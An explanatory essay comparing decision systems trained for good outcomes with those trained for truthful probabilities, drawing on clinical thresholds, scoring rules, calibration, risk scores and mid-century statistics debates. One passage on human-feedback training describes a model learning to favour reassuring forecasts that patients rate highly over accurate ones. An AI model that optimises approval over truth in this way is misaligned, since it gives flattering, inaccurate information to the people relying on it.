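# Machine learning that optimises outcomes and inference that seeks the truth: what the difference means for decision systems

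## Two aims a decision system can have

A decision system is software that makes decisions or helps people make them. Hospitals use such systems to warn of sepsis, and American judges consult them when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 60% of the US population lives where courts use a risk assessment tool.

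The builders of a decision system can aim for good results or for truth. The system is outcome-optimising if they train or select it by how good the results of its outputs are, regardless of what it represents about the world. It is truth-seeking if they train or select it by how well its statements or probabilities match the world, regardless of how anyone uses them. The two aims can diverge because real forecasts contain errors, and the errors that matter most for truth need not be the ones that matter most for results. The aims would coincide for a system that made no errors, and they are easy to confuse because someone who knows the truth can usually act well on it.

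### A clinic and two bad forecasts

Suppose a clinic can give a patient a treatment that always prevents a particular harm, though a real clinic could not assume this. Measured on the same scale, the treatment has a loss of 1 and the harm a loss of 20. If the patient's probability of harm without treatment is p, the expected loss is 20p without treatment and 1 with it. The clinic should therefore treat whenever p exceeds 1/20, or 0.05.

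Doctors have had a general form of this rule for decades, the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. In the clinic B is 20 − 1 = 19 and H is 1, so the formula also gives 0.05. A threshold that low is realistic. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for choosing advanced surgery that ranged from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one.

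A forecast with a smaller error can lead the clinic to a worse decision. Suppose one patient's forecast is 0.40 when the true probability (the share of patients just like this one who come to harm) is 0.10. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, but it does no damage because both numbers are above the threshold of 0.05, so the clinic correctly treats the patient. Another patient's forecast is 0.04 when the true probability is 0.06. The squared error is 0.0004, which is 225 times smaller, but the threshold lies between the two numbers. The clinic sends this patient home and bears an average loss of 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, which is 0.2 more than the loss of 1 from treating.

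### Scoring forecasts and scoring decisions

A prediction loss is a penalty for the distance between a prediction and what happened. What happened to a patient is never 0.06, though. It is harm or no harm, 1 or 0, and nobody can look up the true probability to compute the squared errors above. The clinic can only compare each forecast with the 1 or 0 that followed, and it is not obvious that this rewards a forecaster for stating the true probability. For squared error it does. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the average penalty is

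p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, in 1950, as the first to look for a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. Squared error for yes-or-no events is still called the Brier score. The logarithmic score, which sets the penalty at −log of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper.

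The equation also shows that a mistake that matters may barely change a prediction loss. For patients whose true probability is 0.06, a forecast of 0.06 has an average Brier score of 0.0564, and a forecast of 0.04 has 0.0568. The clinic would need records of more than two thousand such patients before that gap reached twice its standard error, and it would lose 0.2 on each of them in the meantime.

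Decision loss is the extra cost of acting on a prediction, compared with the best decision in hindsight. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, writes it as c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c), where c stands for the real costs, ĉ for the predicted costs, and w* for the best decision under the given costs. In the clinic, sending home a patient who then comes to harm has a decision loss of 19, because a treatment costing 1 would have prevented a harm of 20. Treating a patient who would have been fine has a decision loss of 1. The other two cases have a decision loss of 0.

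Decision loss compares a decision with the best one in hindsight. That is a harsh standard, so we also need regret, which is how much worse a decision rule does, on average or in total, than the best available rule. Treating the patient whose true probability is 0.10 has an average decision loss of 0.9, because the treatment turns out to be unnecessary nine times in ten. Its regret is zero, because a clinic that cannot see the future has no better option. For the patient at 0.06, the average decision loss is 0.06 × 19 = 1.14 for sending the patient home and 0.94 for treating, so sending the patient home has the regret of 0.2 found above. Some work uses the term differently. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) measures regret relative to perfect prediction, which makes it the same as average decision loss.

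Squared error is still relevant to decisions. Flores and colleagues restate a result from 1966: up to a constant factor, the Brier score is the average decision loss over every possible ratio of treatment cost to harm from 0 to 1, with each ratio counting equally. A forecast of 0.40 in place of 0.10 would mislead any clinic whose ratio fell between those two numbers, while a forecast of 0.04 in place of 0.06 would mislead only clinics with a ratio between 0.04 and 0.06. Squared error is therefore a fair summary for a forecaster who does not know who will use the forecast. The clinic in the example has a known ratio, which falls in the narrower range.

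*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that there is no limit to how far a model's fit can diverge from the quality of the decisions based on it, when the decision is to pick the candidate with the highest predicted value from a pool. Fit here means R², which measures how much of the variation in the true values the model captures and has a maximum of 1. Suppose half of a pool of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the model's predictions are exactly right except for one worthless candidate, for which it predicts 1.1. R² is then above 0.995, but the candidate with the highest prediction is worth nothing. A model with a very poor fit can also lead to the best choice. If two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and the model predicts 0 and 11, R² is −199, but the candidate with the highest prediction is the better one.

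### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. If all the patients who get the two forecasts for the clinic are like the two described, the forecasts are not calibrated, because 6% of the patients with a forecast of 0.04 come to harm.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when no decision maker who acts on them as if they were true could have done better by systematically swapping one action for another, whatever the decision maker's payoffs. Miscalibration can therefore be measured by the payoff that people lose by trusting the forecasts, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains.

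Acting on a calibrated forecast is the best policy only on average, and only among policies that use nothing but that forecast. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that a forecaster who ignores the patient and always states the overall rate is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the clinic's patients have a true probability of 0.10 and half have 0.02. A forecast of 0.06 for everybody is calibrated, and it leads the clinic to treat everybody. For each patient at 0.02, the clinic spends 1 to avert an average harm of 0.4, so its regret averages 0.3 per patient over the whole group. That is more than its regret under the miscalibrated forecast of 0.04.

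*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) makes this distinction by splitting regret into a part due to miscalibration and a part that remains after correcting the forecasts. The regret of 0.2 comes entirely from miscalibration, and the clinic could remove it by reading every 0.04 as 0.06. Relabelling can't reduce the regret of 0.3, because the forecast gives two kinds of patient the same number.

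### Three things people call "the outcome"

When an engineer says that a system "optimises outcomes", the outcome may be the recorded label that the model predicts, such as a diagnosis code in a patient's file. It may instead be the result of the decision, such as how the patient fares, and at what cost, after the clinic treats or does not treat them. Or it may be how people who see the output react.

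Even in simple cases, predicting labels accurately may not be enough to get the best results, because the possible decisions need not correspond one to one with the possible labels. *Decisions* (2025), a university course text, gives an example with one disease and three treatments. The mild treatment shortens a sick patient's life by four years and doesn't affect a healthy patient's. The intensive treatment shortens a healthy patient's life by four years and doesn't affect a sick patient's. The intermediate treatment shortens either patient's life by one year. The mild treatment is best when the probability of disease is below 25%, the intensive one when it is above 75%, and the intermediate one when it is in between. A model that outputs only "disease" or "no disease" may be right very often and still not give the doctor enough information to choose a treatment.

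Reactions matter most where people rate what a system produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage in training language models, reviewers judge answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kinds they prefer. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) treats this as a literal case of building preferences into a model, and warns that it can amplify errors when the learned reward departs from true quality. For example, patients who like reassurance might well rate a forecast of 0.04 above one of 0.06, and a system trained on their ratings would be optimising their approval rather than their health.

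The label raises a further difficulty, because it is often a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and picked out eight consequential systems for close study. Four of them show the pattern:

| System | What its users care about | What the model predicts | Decision |
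|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk if released before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement or multiple referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Navigate | Dropping out | Varies by school, for example enrolment until the next autumn | Whether to offer a student help |
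| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Entry to a programme for high-risk patients |

Liu and colleagues think that using cost as a stand-in for illness follows naturally from how institutions generate data, because healthcare systems record much of their information for billing. But people with poor access to care have lower costs than equally ill people with better access. More generally, as *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes, predicting an observable target accurately does not show that the target represents the concept relevant to the decision.

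The clinic can make this mistake without any forecasting error. Suppose its records show only hospital admissions, not harm itself, and that of every hundred patients of a certain kind, six come to harm but only four are admitted. A perfectly calibrated model of admission will output 0.04 for these patients. That number will pass every test against the recorded label, and the clinic will keep sending them home at a regret of 0.2 each. The model predicts admission accurately but understates the risk of harm, which is 0.06, so predictive accuracy is not yet truth-seeking in the full sense.

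### What builders of risk scores usually aim at

Most deployed risk scores are trained to predict accurately, but institutions use them as if they had been trained to produce good decisions. Liu and colleagues find that developers benchmark most of these systems for accuracy, and that no mechanism holds anyone accountable for beneficial results in deployment. Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for the practice of making decisions about individuals with rules that developers have tuned to the narrow goal of predicting some future event.

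Research habits are similar. Flores and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and see how researchers evaluate yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, was the most common measure at two of the conferences, where more than half the papers used it. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% the logarithmic score. The review didn't cover products, but the people who build them learn their methods from research papers.

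Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally serious, which is badly wrong in the clinic. Among patients with a true probability of 0.10, treating nobody is 90% accurate, but its average loss is 2 per patient, compared with 1 for treating everybody. Another popular measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), measures only whether the model ranks people who come to harm above people who do not. ADNEX scores 0.91 out of 1 on it. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. Checking calibration would reveal this fault, but they hold that good ranking and good calibration together still do not show that doctors should use a model, because neither takes account of the consequences of errors.

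Researchers disagree about what builders should aim at instead. Liu's tutorial sets out the view that they should train and judge a model by the decisions it leads to. Gans argues that, under stated conditions, the model should learn only calibrated probabilities, and whoever makes the decision should bring in costs and preferences afterwards. Liu and colleagues argue that builders have to design and test a decision system as an intervention, which requires estimating how each action affects the people concerned.

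## The view that a model should be judged by the decisions it produces

The idea that people should judge a model by its decisions is older than machine learning. Statisticians reached it in the 1930s while arguing about what a statistical test can establish. To decide whether several stars that appear close together form a real group, for example, an astronomer would usually calculate how probable such closeness would be by chance, and reject chance as the explanation if the probability was very small. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that such a test could by itself provide valuable evidence for or against a particular hypothesis. They proposed looking instead for rules of behaviour under which, "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong".

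One such rule is to calculate a number from the data, reject the hypothesis if the number exceeds a fixed cutoff, and otherwise accept it. A statistician can often prove that the rule will reject true hypotheses no more than, for example, once in a hundred times, and may also be able to show that it will reject false ones often enough. But following the rule doesn't show whether a particular hypothesis is true. How to balance the risk of rejecting true hypotheses against that of accepting false ones depends on the consequences of each error, so Neyman and Pearson left that to the investigator. They compared it to deciding how many judges must vote to convict a prisoner, which should depend partly on whether the punishment is death or a fine.

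### Inductive behaviour

Neyman called this approach "inductive behaviour", in contrast to inductive reasoning. Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, illustrates it with a passage from a textbook by the statistician R. A. Fisher. Fisher had breeding data on mice that departed from a hypothesis by more than chance would produce once in a hundred times, and he concluded that the departures were "not fortuitous". Neyman objected that this does not follow, because a true hypothesis would still occasionally produce such data. He thought that Fisher had taken a calculated risk, and that all research ends with a similar act of will, a decision to behave in a certain way from then on.

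Beliefs alone do not determine how to behave. When Neyman boarded a plane for a holiday, he was firmly convinced that it would not crash, but he bought accident insurance anyway. He also did not expect scientific theories to be exactly true. He regarded them as models that were often inadequate but could still be useful for limited purposes.

Fisher never accepted this account of research, and Mayo (1992) argues that Pearson rejected it too. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, traces the difficulty to the word "decide". A manufacturer who tests a sample of lamps decides *to* sell the batch or withhold it, whereas a geneticist who reports that two genes lie on the same chromosome decides *that* they do, and may have no action in mind. Neyman would have answered that the geneticist acts as well. He described how he and his colleagues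 abandoned a model of the distribution of galaxies because it fitted badly, and then had to choose what to observe next. That is a fair description of how research proceeds, but it doesn't show that the only purpose of a scientific conclusion is to help choose the next project.

### States, actions and losses

Abraham Wald turned this way of thinking into a general theory. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper treated testing a hypothesis and estimating a quantity as special cases of a single decision problem. The problem has an unknown state of the world, a set of possible actions, and a loss for each combination of state and action. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible observation. Its risk in a given state is its average loss when that state is the true one.

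In Birnbaum's example, a lamp manufacturer tests 25 lamps from a batch to decide whether to sell it. The batch is good if 4% of its lamps are defective and bad if 10% are. One rule Birnbaum gives is to sell the batch if fewer than three of the tested lamps are defective. The table compares this rule with two stricter ones, for batches much larger than the sample.

| Defective lamps allowed in the sample | Chance of withholding a good batch | Chance of selling a bad batch |
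|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 8% | 54% |
| Up to 1 | 26% | 27% |
| None | 64% | 7% |

No rule in the table is best in both states. If each error has a loss of 1, the percentages are also the risks, and the middle rule has the smallest worst-case risk, 0.27. Wald called a rule chosen this way minimax. If the loss from selling a bad batch rises to 5, the worst-case risks become 2.69, 1.36 and 0.64, and the strictest rule becomes minimax. The minimax rule changed because the losses changed, even though the manufacturer learned nothing new about the lamps.

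Statisticians can work out which rule suits a given set of losses, but they can't supply the losses. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, called the definition of success a subjective matter outside mathematics. He had earlier pointed out that squared error also began as a subjective choice. Gauss compared estimation to a game of chance in which the player can only lose, and he chose the square of the error as the loss because it was the simplest suitable function. On this account no measure of error is neutral, so anyone who asks for the most accurate estimate has already chosen a loss.

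The framework still depends on some facts about the world. The percentages in the table are correct only if the manufacturer draws the sample at random. Neyman stated explicitly that a rule's error rates hold only if the underlying model is adequate. Wald's own complete class theorem further complicates this view, because it connects the rules worth using with rules that act on probabilities for the unknown states.

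### Solving only the problem at hand

Later supporters of the view tried to make fewer assumptions. Suppose a system must sort patients into two groups using n measurements of each patient. The classical method is to estimate the probability distribution of the measurements in each group and derive the boundary between the groups from these. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the boundary is generally a quadratic with n(n + 3)/2 coefficients. With 256 measurements, it has 33,152 coefficients, while a flat boundary needs about 256.

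Vapnik (1999) observes in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* that the quadratic boundary seldom succeeds in practice when there are many measurements, because estimating the two distributions well can take an unpredictably large amount of data. Practitioners therefore usually choose the flat boundary, even when they know that the best one is quadratic and that the model they are using is false.

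Vapnik advises anyone with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". The clinic in the previous section needs to know only whether each patient's probability of harm is above or below 0.05. If it has few records, it may do better to learn directly which side of 0.05 each patient falls on than to estimate every patient's probability. Decision-focused learning extends this approach to more complicated decisions by fitting a model directly to minimise decision loss.

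A drawback of learning only a boundary, as Vapnik's argument implies, is that it solves one problem, whereas knowing the distributions would help solve many. If the treatment became twice as expensive, the clinic's threshold would move from 0.05 to 0.10. A clinic with good probabilities could apply the new threshold the same day, but a clinic with only a boundary would have to learn a new one from its records.

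### Predicting without describing the mechanism

Leo Breiman drew the contrast more broadly in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He had worked as a consultant for thirteen years before returning to academic statistics, where he found that almost every article began by assuming that a particular process had generated the data. He estimated that 98% of statisticians worked this way. The other 2%, along with many people in other fields, treated the process as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well on new cases. Breiman objected that the majority's conclusions "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

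One of Breiman's consulting projects shows what the minority could do. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which compounds contained chlorine, a sign of possible toxicity, without paying chemists to work out the structure of each one. Breiman had the mass spectra (records of the weights of a molecule's fragments) of 30,000 compounds whose structure was known. He used 25,000 of them to build a decision tree from a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectra, then tested it on the other 5,000. The tree correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

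Breiman also argued that many different descriptions of the mechanism often fit the data about equally well. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting equations will usually have errors within 1% of the smallest. Each gives a different account of which variables matter. His remedy for prediction was to combine many models and give up on interpreting any one of them. In a test on recognising letters, a single decision tree misclassified 12.4% of cases, while a "forest" of trees that voted on each case misclassified 3.4%. On a set of diabetes data, the error fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

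Breiman only partly supports the view that a model should be judged by the decisions it produces. He still cared about truth, and thought predictive accuracy was the best available test of how closely a model imitates nature. Predictive accuracy is also different from good decisions. Breiman tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles early enough for the authorities to issue better warnings, which at the highest alert level required children to stay off playgrounds. He counted the project a failure because the forecasts raised too many false alarms.

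A true model can predict worse than a false one. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, notes that researchers in many disciplines assume the opposite, that a model which explains well will also predict well. An example in *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) shows why the assumption fails. A regression estimates one coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another as 4 ± 10. Suppose the second coefficient really is 4 and its standard error is 10. When the second variable equals 1, using the estimated coefficient adds 10² = 100 to the prediction's expected squared error, while setting the coefficient to zero adds only 4² = 16. The model with the zero is false, because the variable does have an effect, but it predicts better. With a hundred times as much data, the standard error would fall to 1, and using the estimate would add only 1 to the expected squared error,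 compared with 16 for the false model. The argument for using a false model is therefore strongest when data are scarce, and it may no longer hold as data accumulate.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg and colleagues asked when a policymaker can do without knowledge of causes. Someone who is thinking of paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and is thinking of taking an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. If X is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the effect of a small change in the action on the payoff is

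dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff. Its size depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain, so the policymaker has to predict Y. The second term is the effect the action has by changing Y, and estimating it requires causal inference. This term is zero for an umbrella, which does not affect the weather. For a rain dance, the first term is zero because the dance has no direct effect on the payoff. An umbrella problem therefore needs predictions with low error, and the model's coefficients need not describe causes. The clinic in the previous section has an umbrella problem, but only because its treatment always works. It only has to predict the harm that would occur without treatment.

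Their main example is hip and knee replacement. Each operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 people covered by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, who had such an operation in 2010. Of these patients, 1.4% died in the first month after surgery and another 4.2% in the following 11 months. These averages are low, but the deaths were concentrated among patients whose risk a model could have predicted. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted the model to two thirds of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest.

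Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. For the riskiest 1%, the results table gives 43.5%, although the text gives 56%. Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated giving the riskiest tenth of operations to other eligible patients with typical risk. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

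The model doesn't explain why patients die, and for this purpose it doesn't need to. But the recommendation depends on two claims about the world. One is that surgery does not itself cause the deaths the model predicts, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month. The other is that the riskiest patients do not benefit more from surgery than other patients. The researchers checked this indirectly, and found that visits to doctors for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. If either claim were false, an accurate forecast of death could still direct surgery to the wrong people.

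Supporters have since made larger claims. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and concluded that each offered a "free lunch", with large benefits at no net cost to the government. They called for more research and careful evaluation, and did not recommend introducing the algorithms everywhere. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found large potential gains from using predictions in American bail decisions, but warned that achieving them requires stating the payoffs clearly and estimating without bias what would have happened under other decisions.

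### Statistical rules against expert judgement

The longest-running evidence for this view comes from psychology. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl concluded that statistical rules never predict less accurately than clinicians when both have the same data and the question has a small number of possible answers. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence and offers an explanation for it.

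The earliest study that Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men who came before the Illinois parole board one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one went on to reoffend. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess also compared his method with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. The psychiatrists were correct for 85% and 80% of the men they expected to keep to their parole, and for 30% and 51% of those they expected to violate it. Burgess predicted success for men with at least ten points and violation for the rest. He was correct for 86% of the first group and 51% of the second. His rule did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each prediction, and it classified every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

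Later reviews found the same pattern. Recht reports that in 2000 Grove and colleagues compared 136 predictions. Rules were clearly more accurate than clinicians in 46% of them, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in under 6%. In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues compared 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52% of them, the two performed comparably in 38%, and clinicians did better in 10%.

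Recht argues that the rules win almost by definition, because of how researchers score the contest. Put everyone with the same data x into one group. Let n be the number of people in the group, N the number in all groups together, and q the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs. If S(p, y) is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, the average penalty is

Σ (n/N) × [q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)],

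where the sum runs over the groups. The best prediction for each group therefore depends only on q and the penalty, and q is a statistic. The formula covers decisions as well. With the clinic's losses as the penalty, it gives the same threshold of 0.05 as before. Recht's name for this is "metrical determinism": once people agree on how to score decisions, they have also fixed which decisions are best.

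A clinician may notice something that is missing from the data. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl replied that we can count how often clinicians are right when they claim to have spotted an exception, and ignore them if they still do worse than the actuarial table. Anyone who already accepts averages as the standard will find that reply hard to reject.

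Recht's explanation limits where Meehl's finding applies but does not weaken it there. The formula identifies the best rule in hindsight, whereas a real rule must rely on past rates. An experienced clinician could beat a rule based on too few cases or on a population that has since changed, so the rules were not guaranteed to win. In the reviews, ordinary rules built from ordinary data matched or beat experts in at least nine comparisons out of ten. But the finding cannot justify using averages as the standard, because every comparison assumed that standard. It also does not extend to open-ended questions, for which Meehl thought clinicians indispensable.

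Recht lists problems that a score on past cases does not measure. Practitioners who defer to rules may lose their expertise, and the rules become less accurate as populations change. Someone who judges systems by their results should count these results too.

### What would count against the view

The view implies that a false model has no defect that matters if it leads to good decisions. On this view, the clinic's forecast of 0.40 for a patient whose true probability of harm was 0.10 was good enough, because it led to the right decision. But what if the patient also reads the forecast and gives up work because of it? A defender of the view can reply that this is a second decision, which the builders should have counted. The same reply applies to every further use of the forecast, however, and the more decisions a forecast has to serve, the less it can depart from the truth. The view is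 therefore most plausible for a system that serves one known decision.

A defender could use the same reply to dismiss any evidence against the view, by describing whatever harm a false model does as a bad decision. The view is testable only if it concerns decisions whose quality builders can measure when they choose the model. Breiman's regressions suggest testing it on models that decide equally well on past cases but give different accounts of the mechanism, and comparing how well they decide when the population changes or a new treatment arrives. If the models closer to the truth regularly did better, falsehood would be a defect that the record of past decisions had not revealed.

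Evidence that decision systems change the outcomes they predict would also count against the view, because a record of good decisions from before a system was introduced might then be a poor guide to its effects. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue that deployed systems can do this. The most awkward result for the view would be that models fitted first to the world regularly led to better decisions than models fitted directly to the decision, since the view judges models by the decisions they produce.

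## The view that inference should be kept separate from decisions

Another view is that inference and decisions should be separate tasks. One person or model estimates how probable something is, without considering how the estimate will be used. Whoever has to act then combines that estimate with how bad each possible outcome would be for them. Many supporters recommend this division because it lets people who want different things use the same findings, so they need not think that truth matters more than results.

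### Factories and laboratories

Fisher argued early and angrily against merging inference with decision-making. In a 1955 paper, whose summary the blog Error Statistics reprinted in *R.A. Fisher* (2018), he attacked treating significance tests in science as "some kind of acceptance procedure". The lamp manufacturer's test is an acceptance procedure. Fisher thought three phrases had misled mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences: "repeated sampling from the same population", errors of the "second kind" (failures to reject a false hypothesis) and "inductive behavior".

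All three phrases suit a factory, where the manufacturer samples batch after batch, knows what sort of bad batch to guard against, and has an action to take once the result is known. A scientist with a single set of results may not be able to say what repeating the experiment would involve. Lindley (1977), in *The Distinction between Inference and Decision*, gives the example of 12 trials with nine successes and three failures, where it is unclear whether a repetition would also have exactly 12 trials or might have 13 if time allowed.

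The scientist's plan for when to stop matters because an error rate depends on results that could have occurred but did not. Suppose the scientist observes nine successes and three failures, and tests the hypothesis that success and failure are equally likely. If the plan was to run 12 trials, the chance of at least nine successes under that hypothesis is 7.3%, so a test at the 5% level would not reject it. If the plan was to stop at the third failure, the chance of at least nine successes before then is 3.3%, so the same data would lead to rejection.

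In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, Neyman (1956) answered the charge that Wald knew nothing about experimental design by pointing out that 58 of the 167 pages in Wald's book mentioned experiments. More seriously, he argued that a theory of tests needs alternative hypotheses and both kinds of error. That is a good reason to study how often a test misses a false hypothesis, but it does not show that a scientific finding is a decision.

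### Decisions and conclusions

The American statistician John Tukey wanted to keep both decisions and conclusions. *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022) summarises his 1955 talk on the subject, which was published in 1960. For Tukey, deciding means to "act for the present as if" something were so, while a conclusion is a statement that people accept "unless and until unusually strong evidence to the contrary arises".

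A decision can be sensible even when the person making it is very unsure. Lakens's example is someone who buys a train ticket for a holiday three months away and also takes out life insurance in case they die tomorrow. Similarly, a researcher with plenty of other ideas might drop one after a single study finds no effect, even if the study had a 20% chance of missing a real one, but should not announce that the effect does not exist. Other people will build on a conclusion, so Tukey wanted scientists to reach conclusions only with low error rates, and without considering the consequences.

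He thought science needed conclusions because it is decentralised. Scientists cannot gather in one room to pool their evidence, so they have to tell each other what they have found. It helps them little to hear that a colleague with different evidence and a different problem decided to act as if a hypothesis were true, and much more to hear that the colleague considers it established.

Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, finds it curious that Tukey assigned one kind of test to conclusions and another to decisions when the two are mathematically identical in practice. But people can use the same calculation for two purposes, so this objection is not decisive. A bigger problem is that researchers have had to reject more past conclusions than the reported error rates would have suggested, as Lakens points out. Tukey's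 scheme also requires someone to judge how low an error rate must be, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without considering the consequences of errors.

### Probabilities first, utilities afterwards

Lindley's version has no such cutoff, because nobody accepts anything. Let θ be the unknown quantity and x the data. Inference consists of applying Bayes' theorem,

p(θ|x) ∝ p(x|θ) p(θ),

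which multiplies the probability of each value of θ before the data by the probability of the data under that value. Anyone who has to act then assigns a utility u(d, θ) to each possible decision d, and chooses the d that maximises

∫ u(d, θ) p(θ|x) dθ.

Utilities appear only in the second formula. Every decision that depends on θ uses the same p(θ|x), so one person can do the inference for everybody.

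If good and bad batches are equally common and the lamp manufacturer finds one defective lamp among the 25, the probability of that result is 0.375 for a good batch and 0.199 for a bad one. The probability that the batch is bad is therefore 0.199/(0.375 + 0.199), or about 0.35. If each error has a loss of 1, selling has an expected loss of 0.35 and withholding 0.65, so the manufacturer should sell. If selling a bad batch instead has a loss of 5, the probability that the batch is bad is still 0.35, but the expected loss of selling rises to about 1.7, so the manufacturer should withhold the batch.

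Lindley also showed that a rule with good error rates can be a poor guide to the evidence. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under one hypothesis, and anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9 under the other. A rule that rejects the first hypothesis when x exceeds 0.95 has an error rate of 5% in each direction. If x is 0.99, the rule rejects the first hypothesis, although that value is equally likely under both hypotheses and so is not evidence for either. If x is 1.01, the rule also rejects the first hypothesis, with the same error rates, although that value proves the first hypothesis false.

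Lindley's scheme requires p(θ), the probabilities before the data. Two people may disagree about them and so draw different inferences from the same experiment. Lindley replied that error rates also depend on something outside the data, namely results that nobody observed. His scheme also takes p(x|θ) as known, which is a large assumption when the model is false. He derived Bayes' theorem from requirements on reasonable decisions, and held that people make inferences because they may be useful in action, not because inference is valuable for its own sake. He wanted to separate inference and decision as two steps of one process, so he disagreed with Wald less than Fisher did.

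### Can a scientist stop at probabilities?

More than twenty years earlier, Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, had argued that the two steps cannot be separated. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

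Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept them. Jeffrey's example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and a probability high enough for the monkeys may be too low for the children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for everyone will therefore give the wrong guidance to either the doctor or the vet. The problem is worse for a law of nature, because the law bears on a great many decisions and a mistake would do a different amount of harm in each.

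Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgement. This does not seem to follow, because someone can be 90% confident of rain without accepting any further hypothesis about their own confidence. In Lindley's scheme, the scientist calculates the probability and never has to decide whether it is high enough. The scientist does still have to accept the data and the model used in the calculation.

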